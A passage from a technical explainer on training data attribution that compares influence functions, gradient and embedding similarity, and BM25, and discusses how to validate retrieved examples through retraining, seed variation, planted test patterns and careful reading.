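$$\nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z) = \big[(p_q - y_q) \cdot (p_z - y_z)\big]\,(f_q \cdot f_z)$$

Here $p$ lists the model's label probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the example's own label and a 0 for the others. The second factor is the dot product of the embeddings. With two labels, the first factor is positive if the query and the training example have the same label and negative if they don't, and it grows with the model's error on the training example. Last-layer gradient similarity is embedding similarity adjusted for the labels and the model's error, so it isn't surprising that the two performed about equally well. The result doesn't show how similarity compares with influence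 computed over a whole network, though the researchers found that influence over BERT's top five layers ranked examples much as influence over the last layer alone did.

They also checked each method by comparing its ranking of the training examples for a trained model with its ranking for a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings match, they can't reflect much of what the model learned, so the correlation between them should be close to zero. On SST-2, it was between 0.005 and 0.056 for the similarity methods, and about −0.3 for influence functions and the gradient dot product. Using the cosine of the gradients instead of their dot product gave −0.02. On MNLI, the correlation was close to zero for every method. BM25 would fail this check, with a correlation of 1, because its ranking doesn't depend on the model.

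Another experiment came closer to the developer's problem. Models trained on MNLI tend to assume that one sentence implies another if the two share many words, which is an artifact. The researchers collected cases where the model had made this mistake and measured the word overlap within the training pairs that each method ranked first. The average overlap was 0.56 for Euclidean distance and cosine, and 0.55 for the normalised gradient methods. The methods without normalisation and the embeddings' dot product scored 0.43 or 0.44, not much above the 0.40 of random choice. Similarity in a general-purpose text encoder not trained on the task scored 0.38 or 0.39. Using embeddings from the model under investigation mattered more for finding an artifact than using gradients.

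The methods differed most clearly in running time. On a graphics processor from 2015, computing influence over the top five layers took about five minutes per query, while computing similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. For all 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, that comes to about six days for influence and under 0.2 seconds for similarity. Computing influence over only the last layer took under 0.01 seconds per query, so most of the gap came from the extra layers.

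The gap is still large for language models. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on six models, using 100 prompts and 100,000 training documents. EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 GPUs for a model with 1 billion parameters.

For that model, BM25 and EK-FAC shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When the researchers left out the Hessian, the overlap fell to 1%. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt. For a question about opening locked doors, BM25's third-ranked document was an irrelevant text about Scrum, a method for managing software projects. EK-FAC ranked that text 9,772nd.

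Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 as a first filter and computing influence only for the documents that pass. But in their study, only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were among BM25's top 1,000, so a filter that kept 1,000 documents would discard nearly three-quarters of the documents EK-FAC ranks highest. The study compared the two rankings without retraining, so we can't tell from it which is more accurate.

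### Documents that state a fact and documents that taught it

Work on facts shows more clearly where similarity and influence differ. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) defined fact tracing as finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular factual statement. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and kept the questions it could answer only after fine-tuning. They assumed that the model had learned each answer from the sentences that stated it, and scored each method on how high it ranked those sentences.

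The score was the mean reciprocal rank. If the first sentence that states the fact is third in the list, the question scores 1/3, and the final score is the average over all questions. BM25 scored 0.78, TracIn at most 0.62, and embeddings at most 0.64, while a combination of TracIn and embeddings reached 0.68. TracIn and the embeddings scored lower even though their task was easier, since they had to rank only a few hundred candidate sentences per question.

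BM25 had an advantage because a sentence that states a fact usually names the same people and places as the question. The gradient methods were also at a disadvantage, since mT5's original training had included Wikipedia and fine-tuning on a sentence may have added little. Akyürek and colleagues removed both effects by using invented facts about entities that appeared under several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". BM25 then scored 0.88, while TracIn and embeddings scored almost exactly 1.

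The passages that state a fact may not be the ones that taught it to the model. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an influence method of the same name, tested this on the same Wikipedia benchmark. TRAK scored 0.42 at finding the passages that state the facts, against 0.77 for BM25. The researchers then removed different sets of passages and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on the questions fell by 34% without the passages TRAK ranked highest, by 10% without those BM25 ranked highest, and by 12% without the passages that state the facts.

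The model could evidently answer many questions whose answers were not in its fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that it may combine facts, such as "the largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", to infer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt. It may also learn from sentence patterns. A sentence that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help the model call a person from Korea "Korean", even though the sentence doesn't mention Korea.

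The same work found a similar gap with embeddings. The researchers trained a model to match images with captions, then removed training pairs to weaken particular matches. Removing the 400 pairs that TRAK ranked highest reduced the similarity between an image and its caption by 0.36 on average, while removing the 400 nearest pairs in the model's embedding space reduced it by only 0.11.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TrackStar, examined the same question using a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training set of 365 million web passages. Retraining such a model was infeasible, so the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over each method's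 top ten passages, for about 5,400 facts. Gecko, in the table below, is a general-purpose text encoder from Google.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the model's probability of the fact more than twice as much. In a smaller experiment on Wikipedia, sentences annotated as matching the fact raised that probability by only 0.52%, against 0.90% for those TrackStar retrieved.

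The one-step test favours gradient methods, because the dot product of two gradients estimates the effect of such a step. Even so, an unnormalised gradient dot product achieved only +0.04%, because it often returned long, irrelevant passages. The removal experiment with TRAK doesn't favour gradient methods in this way, and it supports the same conclusion. Sindlinger and colleagues' controlled test, which also used BM25 as its baseline, had more mixed results.

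Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported the answer without stating it. For a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues think the model may have been guessing from the name. Other results look like noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

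Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, the case a developer cares about most. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were defensible. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Far more of the passages only partly matched the question or the answer. A developer looking for the document that taught the model a false fact may therefore find nothing, because no document stated it. BM25 is the better tool for checking whether the training data supports a claim, but influence appears better for explaining why the model made it.

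The gap may narrow as models improve, though it was still wide at 8 billion parameters. TrackStar ranked fact-stating passages higher for larger models and later in training, which suggests that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses BM25 as a control in studying how language models learn grammar from sentences that don't contain the construction in question. It is designed to compare the effect of removing the 60,000 most influential of these sentences with that of removing the 60,000 that BM25 ranks highest. If the first group mattered only because of its vocabulary, removing the second should have about the same effect.

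### Similarity in current systems

Similarity remains the practical choice for very large training sets. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public tool for the OLMo language models that searches all of a model's several trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with its output, while the user waits. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the text affected the output.

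Steerling-8B searches by meaning instead of exact wording. Madsen and colleagues divided its training data into about 11 billion chunks, most about a paragraph long, and stored an embedding for each. They compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, which still left an index of about 808 gigabytes. To trace an output, the system averages the model's internal representation over a chunk of generated text and retrieves the stored chunks with the highest cosine similarity.

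However, the stored embeddings come from a different model, a small text encoder that the company had already used to label the data. A second small network translates Steerling's representation into that encoder's space. The search starts from what Steerling computed, but the encoder determines which training chunks count as similar. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index as queries, the search returned the right chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the embeddings does little damage to the search, but it doesn't test the translation step, because those queries were already in the encoder's space.

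Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, try to get influence rankings with as little compute as similarity search. They compute gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, using only an adapter on the target model, and rank the examples by the cosine of each pair of gradients. They then train a small text encoder so that the cosines between its embeddings reproduce those rankings as closely as possible. Scoring a new training example then takes one pass through the encoder and no gradients. On a target model with 4 billion parameters, this was 35 times as fast as LoGra, an efficient gradient method.

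One of their tests was to find 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 conversations, using other toxic examples as queries. A method would score 1 if it ranked every toxic example above all the other conversations. BM25 scored 0.29, the target model's own embeddings 0.40, and the small encoder without the special training 0.54. With the training, the encoder scored 0.65, close to the 0.66 of the best gradient method, LESS. LESS took 80 minutes, and Influcoder took about six, including the training. In a fact-tracing test with about 5,500 candidates, BM25 had the lowest mean reciprocal rank of the seven methods, 0.58 compared with 0.83 for Influcoder. BM25's lead in the earlier studies therefore doesn't hold everywhere.

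Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data the encoder wasn't trained on, so a developer with a new dataset would have to compute gradients and retrain it. The rankings it learns from also leave out curvature and cover only the adapter. Because they use cosine similarity, they don't estimate leave-one-out effects.

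## Checking that the retrieved examples affected the prediction

The developer with the mislabelled tweet now has a list of training tweets, but a different method would have given her a different list. Before reading either list, she can check whether its tweets affected the prediction by removing them and retraining the classifier. A single result is easy to misread, so she also needs to compare it with the effect of removing random tweets, repeat the test several times, try a second method and, if possible, run the test on data where she already knows the answer.

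### Removing the top examples and retraining

Suppose deleting the 50 highest-scoring tweets and retraining the classifier lowers the probability of the label "toxic" from 0.9 to 0.6. This drop alone is weak evidence that those particular tweets affected the prediction, because retraining can change a prediction even when the data stays the same. Also, if most of the 50 tweets are labeled toxic, deleting them leaves fewer toxic examples and makes the classifier slightly less likely to label any tweet toxic.

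She therefore repeats the test with 50 random tweets that have the same labels and similar lengths. If the probability falls to 0.62 again, her list fails the check, because almost any 50 tweets of that kind would have had the same effect. If it stays near 0.9, the tweets on her list affected the prediction more than ordinary tweets do.

The list can also fail less clearly, when the probability doesn't move at all. The scores may be wrong, or the classifier may learn the same thing from the remaining tweets. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates the second possibility with two neighbouring training points near the boundary between two classes: removing either one barely moves the boundary, but removing both moves it a long way. The developer should therefore try removing groups of increasing size. In the 2021 experiment with film reviews,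 the nearest examples by Euclidean distance mattered only when the researchers removed 500 of them, not 50.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* applies this test to five 67-million-parameter language models trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "themselves" and its subject. For each phenomenon and model, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the construction itself, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained from scratch. As a control, they instead removed a random sentence for each one on that list, with the same length and similarly common words. Every retrained model started from the same initial parameters as its original and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order.

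Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences BM25 chose, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. The researchers measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they had not used to compute the scores.

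They also checked whether the removed sentences helped accuracy in general. Removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing those selected for another phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3. The developer can similarly check whether removing the retrieved examples changes her classifier's other predictions as much as the one she is investigating.

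The largest drops were mostly on constructions that the models had hardly learned, where a small change in the data may be enough to disturb the result. The experiment also tested large groups of sentences, so it doesn't show that any single sentence's score is accurate. The researchers had to train 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. The developer can retrain a small classifier many times, but this isn't feasible with a large language model, so Chang and colleagues used a single extra training step instead.

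### Repeating the test with different seeds

Training a neural network starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. The developer needs to know whether removing her 50 tweets would have had the same effect with another seed.

K and Søgaard tested how much attribution scores depend on a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. They varied both while training small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones. For each of 200 test images, they compared the training images' scores in one model with their scores in another. They then trained two separate sets of 20 models, averaged the scores within each set, and compared the averages.

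| Scores | Rank correlation, two single models | Rank correlation, two averages of 20 | Shared top 10%, two single models | Shared top 10%, two averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, by retraining | 0.05 | 0.13 | 17% | 26% |
| Influence function | 0.04 | 0.00 | 29% | 29% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.75 | 0.94 | 62% | 82% |
| Representer points | 0.94 | 1.00 | 68% | 93% |
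| Gradients, dot product | 0.60 | 0.75 | 58% | 87% |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.90 | 0.99 | 62% | 89% |

The first row matters most because its scores are not estimates. The researchers removed each image and retrained, yet the ranking from one model was almost unrelated to the ranking from another. Researchers often judge influence functions by how well they predict leave-one-out effects, but here those effects themselves varied widely between models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues for the same objection, that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining.

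The task may have made the problem look worse than it usually is. The classifiers were right on at least 95% of the images, and removing one easy image out of 1,000 probably changes very little. If most of the true effects are close to zero, the differences between two models are mainly noise. Averaging should then help, and it did for most methods, but the influence function's rankings remained unrelated.

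High stability doesn't show that a method is right, either, since BM25 would get a perfect score in every column.

The developer should run both removals with perhaps five seeds. If removing her top 50 tweets lowers the probability by 0.3 on average, while random removals change it by between −0.05 and +0.05, the effect is real. If the two ranges overlap, she can't claim an effect. She should also compute the scores for several trained models. If every model makes the same error but the list of top tweets changes completely with the seed, a list may still describe one particular model, but it's a poor guide to what she should change before training the next one. K and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over models for this reason.

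### Why estimates and retraining disagree in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested influence estimates on a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

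On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same measure ranged from 0.36 to 0.69 across five networks, so not all the estimates were bad.

Accuracy also varied between queries. For the smallest digit network, the correlation was 0.92 on one test image and 0.38 on another. The estimates were much more accurate for the highest-scoring training images than for those with low scores, which helps a developer who only wants to see the top of the list.

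When Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation with retraining fell below 0.15. But retraining was not reliable there either. They trained the finished model for two more passes over all the data, without removing any images, and the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68, enough to hide any effect of removing a single image. They suggest measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

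Part of the trouble is that training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. In the four-label model from earlier, the training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and full training takes the prediction, $\theta$, to 4. Suppose training stops early, at $\theta = 3$. The developer then removes the label 1 and continues training until the loss stops falling, which takes $\theta$ to 5. Half of this rise of 2 comes from the extra training, which would have taken $\theta$ to 4 even with all four labels. The influence formula, applied at $\theta = 3$, gives a shift of $\tfrac{1}{4} \times (3 - 1) = 0.5$.

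Curvature causes a different problem because the inverse Hessian divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature there. Where the curvature is 0.001, the gradient is multiplied by 1,000, so a nearly flat direction can dominate the score. If the curvature is −0.001, the factor is −1,000, and an example that helped in that direction appears harmful. The Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping reduce these problems but also change what the score measures. With damping of 0.01, for example, the factor for a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91.

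A deep network also has many sets of parameters that fit the training data about equally well, and retraining from scratch may lead to a different set than continuing to train the finished model. An influence function describes only the region around the finished model's parameters. Basu and colleagues found that the two ways of retraining gave similar results, and continued from the finished model to save computation. But Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the difference between the two was one of the main reasons influence estimates disagree with retraining.

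Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between the formula and retraining into five parts and measured each: the effects of starting point, damping and early stopping, and the errors from assuming a linear response and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. On tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. In a small language model, early stopping contributed the most. A better algorithm could reduce only the last two parts, which are errors of calculation. The other three arise because the formula estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures.

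### What the scores measure instead

Grosse and colleagues' description of the score, as the response to a small adjustment of the finished model, comes from Bae and colleagues, who call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished model's parameters, $\theta_s$, and finds the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2$$

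$D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. With the squared loss of the four-label model, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term favors a higher loss on $z$, the example under study. The third keeps the parameters near their current values, and $\lambda$ is the damping.

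In the four-label model stopped at $\theta = 3$, with no damping, minimising this expression for the label 1 moves $\theta$ to about 3.67. This shift of 0.67 is fairly close to the 0.5 given by the formula, but far from the shift of 2 that came from removing the label and finishing training.

The same pattern appeared in real networks. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three alternatives for five networks that Bae and colleagues trained on handwritten digits.

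| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The researchers deleted only 20 images per network, so the individual figures are imprecise. They also chose the images at random, whereas Basu and colleagues mostly tested the most influential ones, for which the estimates are more accurate. This difference may explain why the correlations with retraining look so much worse here.

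Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile and give accurate answers to a different question. They argue that these answers still help find influential or mislabelled examples, because those tasks don't depend on the exact result of retraining. This interpretation remains common. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance. Others have questioned the tests. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote that the reason for the fragility remained unclear, and they examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

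The reply works better for some purposes than others. The proximal response is reasonable to measure if the developer wants to know which training tweets her finished classifier's answer is sensitive to. But if she plans to delete tweets and train again, she needs to know the effect of retraining, which even an accurate estimate of the proximal response doesn't establish.

There is some evidence that estimates of the proximal response can help find groups of examples whose removal affects a retrained model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* interprets its scores as such estimates, and removing the groups they selected and retraining from scratch had a clear effect. Scores that can't predict the effect of removing one example may therefore still identify an influential group. However, they estimate the size of the group's effect poorly, because the linear estimate gets worse as the group grows.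 In Bae and colleagues' experiments, this error rose sharply with the share of the data removed. The developer should therefore use the scores to choose the group and retraining to measure its effect.

### Comparing one method with another

If retraining takes too much compute, the developer can at least score the tweets with a second method. Disagreement between the two methods is informative only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. For example, two versions of the same influence function should return similar sets of tweets, and if they don't, her result depends on details of the calculation.

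Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 language models, made by fine-tuning each of seven base models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on each of five datasets. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. Each method used one of four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate text encoder, or shared words. The comparison used 1,000 random documents for each fine-tuned model.

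They measured agreement between two methods in three ways. First, they checked whether documents close together in one method's representation were also close together in the other's. Second, they computed the correlation between the two methods' rankings for each query. Third, they drew random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which document the other would rank higher.

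Methods that used the same source of information usually represented documents similarly, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Between methods with different sources, agreement was low on all three measures. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible, lower than Pezeshkpour and colleagues found with BERT in 2021. One method predicted another's pairwise order with consistently more than 75% accuracy only when both used the same source (guessing would give 50%). Between sources, only word overlap and text encoders predicted each other's order with more than 65% accuracy.

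Even among gradient methods, adding the Hessian changed the rankings. Rankings from gradient similarity had almost no correlation with those from an influence function, although each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can rank the whole dataset differently and still agree on which of two documents matters more.

That conclusion may be too favorable. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranks every document in exact reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. Strong prediction with almost no average correlation could mean that the rankings agree on some queries and are reversed on others. A reversed ranking is a serious failure for the developer because it shows her the tweets that opposed the error as the ones that caused it.

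The researchers also read the documents that four of the methods placed close together. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a standard prompt template. Gradients and embeddings were more likely to group documents by the kind of response, which sometimes produced odd groupings, such as refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

Schoenegger and Roth advise that when a method needs a lot of compute, the lighter method used to filter its candidates should draw on the same source of information. This counts against Anders and colleagues' suggestion to use BM25 to select candidates for an influence function. Schoenegger and Roth tested only fine-tuned adapters and didn't remove any data, so their study can't show which method was right when two disagreed. Agreement doesn't prove that two methods are right either, because methods that leave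 out the same part of the network can make the same mistake.

### Testing on data where the responsible examples are known

The developer can also create an error whose cause she knows. She might add a made-up word to 100 friendly tweets, label them toxic, train the classifier and confirm that it classifies any tweet containing that word as toxic. An attribution method that works should rank those 100 tweets near the top when explaining such a prediction. If it returns ordinary rude tweets instead, she has little reason to trust it on an error she doesn't understand.

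K and Søgaard tested this by adding a small mark to 100 training images of the digit 0, relabelling them as 1, and training 20 models. When they averaged scores over the 20 models, every method they tested gave the altered training images more influence than the clean ones on test images of a 0 with the same mark. On a second dataset, with the letters A and B, only TracIn and the gradient cosine did so. Representer points failed there despite being among the most stable methods, and the results for individual models varied widely. A planted mark is also an unusually strong and simple cause, so a method that finds it may still miss a natural one.

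Sindlinger and colleagues' controlled test uses patterns that occur naturally in text. They trained pairs of models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, removing the sentences with a given property from one model's training data. If only the model trained on the full text learned the property, the removed sentences were evidently responsible, and a good attribution method should find them.

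The properties included four grammatical constructions. One was the use of quantity words after "there are", where "few cars" is grammatical and "all cars" is not. Another was the choice of reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy hurt himself". The other two were words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and restrictions on word order in questions. The researchers also studied facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The main corpus contained few of the facts in their benchmark, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

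Removing the sentences usually reduced accuracy on grammar to near chance. In the models trained on the most text, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. But accuracy on the "there are" construction stayed well above chance, perhaps because the filters had missed some sentences.

Facts were harder to remove. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell by only 3.2 percentage points, and the filtered model did better on some questions. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, stopped the model from ranking Warsaw above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers therefore tested the attribution methods only on queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 261 facts for the Wikipedia model.

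To rank the training sentences, they used a contrast score, the influence on a correct sentence minus the influence on an incorrect version of it:

$$\Delta(z) = \text{influence}(z, \text{correct}) - \text{influence}(z, \text{incorrect})$$

Suppose the correct sentence is "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect one is "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence about a boy's injury might have an influence of 0.8 on both, which gives a contrast of 0. "The king crowned himself" might have an influence of 0.5 on the correct sentence and 0.1 on the incorrect one, which gives a contrast of 0.4. Ranking by ordinary influence would put the injury sentence first because it shares a topic with the query. Subtracting the two influences removes the effect of the shared topic and leaves the effect on the choice of pronoun.

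For the largest models, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property varied widely by property. With the best method other than BM25 for each property, it was 86% for the "there are" construction, at most 51% for question word order and for words like "anymore", and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was at most 35% in the main corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, presumably because the two versions differ only in the pronoun, so matching that one word is enough. On facts, it did worse than the influence methods. The two versions there differ only in the answer, such as "France" or "Germany", so BM25's contrast scored any sentence about France roughly as high as one that also mentioned Paris.

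Nobody has a contrast score in ordinary use, because it requires a second version of the output that differs only in the property of interest, and someone has to know which version is correct. The developer starts with one wrong prediction and doesn't yet know which property caused it. She could compare "yo! that's sick" with the same tweet without the exclamation mark, but only if she already suspected that the exclamation mark was the cause.

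Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. The results were fairly similar for the "there are" construction, question word order and facts. This ranking was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", so the figures above overstate what a user would see.

Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. A few named neither and contained just a phrase such as "capital of".

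The design of the test doesn't support reading the 19% as a failure rate. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the evidence for a fact, they deleted the sentences that named both entities and also, for names with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the sentences that named only one. Removing either group could have made the model lose the fact, but only sentences with both names counted as correct retrievals. Sentences about Paris alone may have taught the model to answer "France", or they may have scored highly because they share a word with the query. To find out, someone would have to remove only the single-name sentences that K-FAC retrieved, retrain, and compare the result with random removal over several seeds, whereas this study used a single seed throughout.

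## Why retrieved examples are hard to read

If the developer's list of 50 tweets passes its checks, she knows that these tweets contributed to the error, but not which parts of them mattered. Each tweet has a single score for all of its words and its label together.

A ranked list of a language model's training documents shows each document's total influence score, but not which parts of the text produced it. The model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens, so the document's influence score is also a sum, with one contribution from each token. A score of 0.4 could come from one phrase that contributes 0.4, from 400 tokens that contribute 0.001 each, or from one paragraph that contributes 1.0 and another that contributes −0.6.

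The reader has to compare the retrieved examples and guess what they share. Pezeshkpour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pattern she might be looking for. Granular patterns are single words or tokens, such as an exclamation mark. Abstract patterns are properties of the whole text, such as two sentences sharing many words. She usually doesn't know in advance which kind caused the error.

Long documents make this harder, but short ones can be hard too. Pezeshkpour and colleagues missed the classifier's reliance on exclamation marks when they read the tweets, though each was only a line or two long. When they later masked these marks in tweets that contained them, 7.6% of the classifier's predictions changed, compared with 1.8% when they masked a random token.

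### How long the reading takes

At 250 words a minute, the developer needs 20 minutes to read ten documents of 500 words each. That is enough to read each document once for a single prediction, with no time to compare them. Reading the top 500 documents instead of the top ten would take her nearly 17 hours.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning. The researchers limited each document to 512 tokens because longer passages are hard to interpret and usually cover several topics. Even so, reading the top 500 documents for each of one model's 80 questions would have taken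 roughly 1,000 hours.

Much of that time would have gone on text with no visible connection to the question. When asked for the common name of a housefly's larva, the larger model correctly answered "maggot". The sixth most influential document was a pest-control company's web page of about 300 words. One sentence says the larvae are called maggots. The rest describes the diseases flies carry and advises readers to cover their trash cans, fix their window screens and buy sticky traps.

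The developer can't assume that her reading will still be useful when she moves to another model, either. Ruis and colleagues asked both of their models, which had the same pretraining data, the same 36 questions. For a given question, the documents' influence scores in the two models had an average correlation of only 0.02. The models usually worded their answers differently, which may explain part of this. But they gave exactly the same answer to a question about the capital of Belgium, and the correlation was still only 0.19.

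### One example can have several links to the query

A training document usually shares more than one feature with the query, and any of them could explain its score. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a feature that tends to occur alongside the one the researcher is studying.

In Ruis and colleagues' study, the most influential document for a question about the world's tallest mountain was a list of trivia questions with answers. The fifth item gives the name and height of Mount Everest, which seems to explain the list's influence, though the same list was also among the top ten documents for three other factual questions. One asked about the largest ocean, which the list also covers. For the other two, the list could have been influential because of another of its answers, or just because of its question-and-answer format.

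The format of an answer can affect documents' influence scores more than a reader would expect. For the smaller model, the scores of the 5 million documents had a correlation of 0.63 between a question asking for the chemical symbol for gold and one asking for the name of a housefly's larva. The average correlation between factual questions was 0.06. The two subjects are unrelated, but both answers were single short sentences that ended with a word in quotation marks. Ruis and colleagues think this similarity explains the correlation. Someone reading the top documents for the gold question would probably look for chemistry and overlook the punctuation.

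An obvious match can also be misleading. For the calculation (5 − 3) × 12, the second most influential document was a worksheet on the order of operations, and one of its exercises contains 5 − 3. But the same worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its worked solutions in general probably mattered more than that one subtraction. A reader who saw only the results for this calculation might conclude instead that the model had learned the answer to 5 − 3 from the worksheet.

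Readers sometimes miss a real link between a query and a retrieved example because they look for the wrong word. Sindlinger and colleagues used queries with expressions such as "at all" and "anymore". About 30% of the retrieved sentences that contained such an expression had a different one from the query, so a search for the query's expression would miss them.

The relevant sentence may also be in another language. For the question about the tallest mountain, one influential document was a Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old American who had climbed Everest. For the question about Belgium's capital, another was a French article on the country's constitutional reform, which mentions in passing that Brussels is the capital. Ruis and colleagues found only those documents in other languages that shared a keyword with the question, and they say they probably missed most of the relevant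 ones.

Images have the same problem, though they take only seconds to look at. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to tell sheep from cows from pictures, some of which had an artificial red patch. When it mistook a sheep for a cow, the most influential training images showed sheep with the patch. Since the query also showed a sheep, a person could easily assume that the animal made those images influential. The researchers identified the patch by mapping which pixels in a training image made it influential.

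### Some patterns appear only across many examples

Some patterns are visible only across the whole list of retrieved examples, so reading one document carefully won't reveal them. *Small edits, large models* (2026) trained a language model on 236 documents, about half of which were Wikipedia edits from an advocacy effort. It then used MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, to rank the documents by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare. The ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits in each of five runs, which had the training data in different orders. If the edits had no special influence, the chance of this happening in a single run would be about one in a thousand.

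The researchers could see that the top ten documents had a common origin because they knew where each one came from. Without that information, a reader comparing the ten passages would have had no reason to suspect it. Reading the top document closely would have helped little, since the order within the top ten varied between runs. For general queries about the same subjects, the advocacy edits made up only about half of the top ten, as expected by chance.

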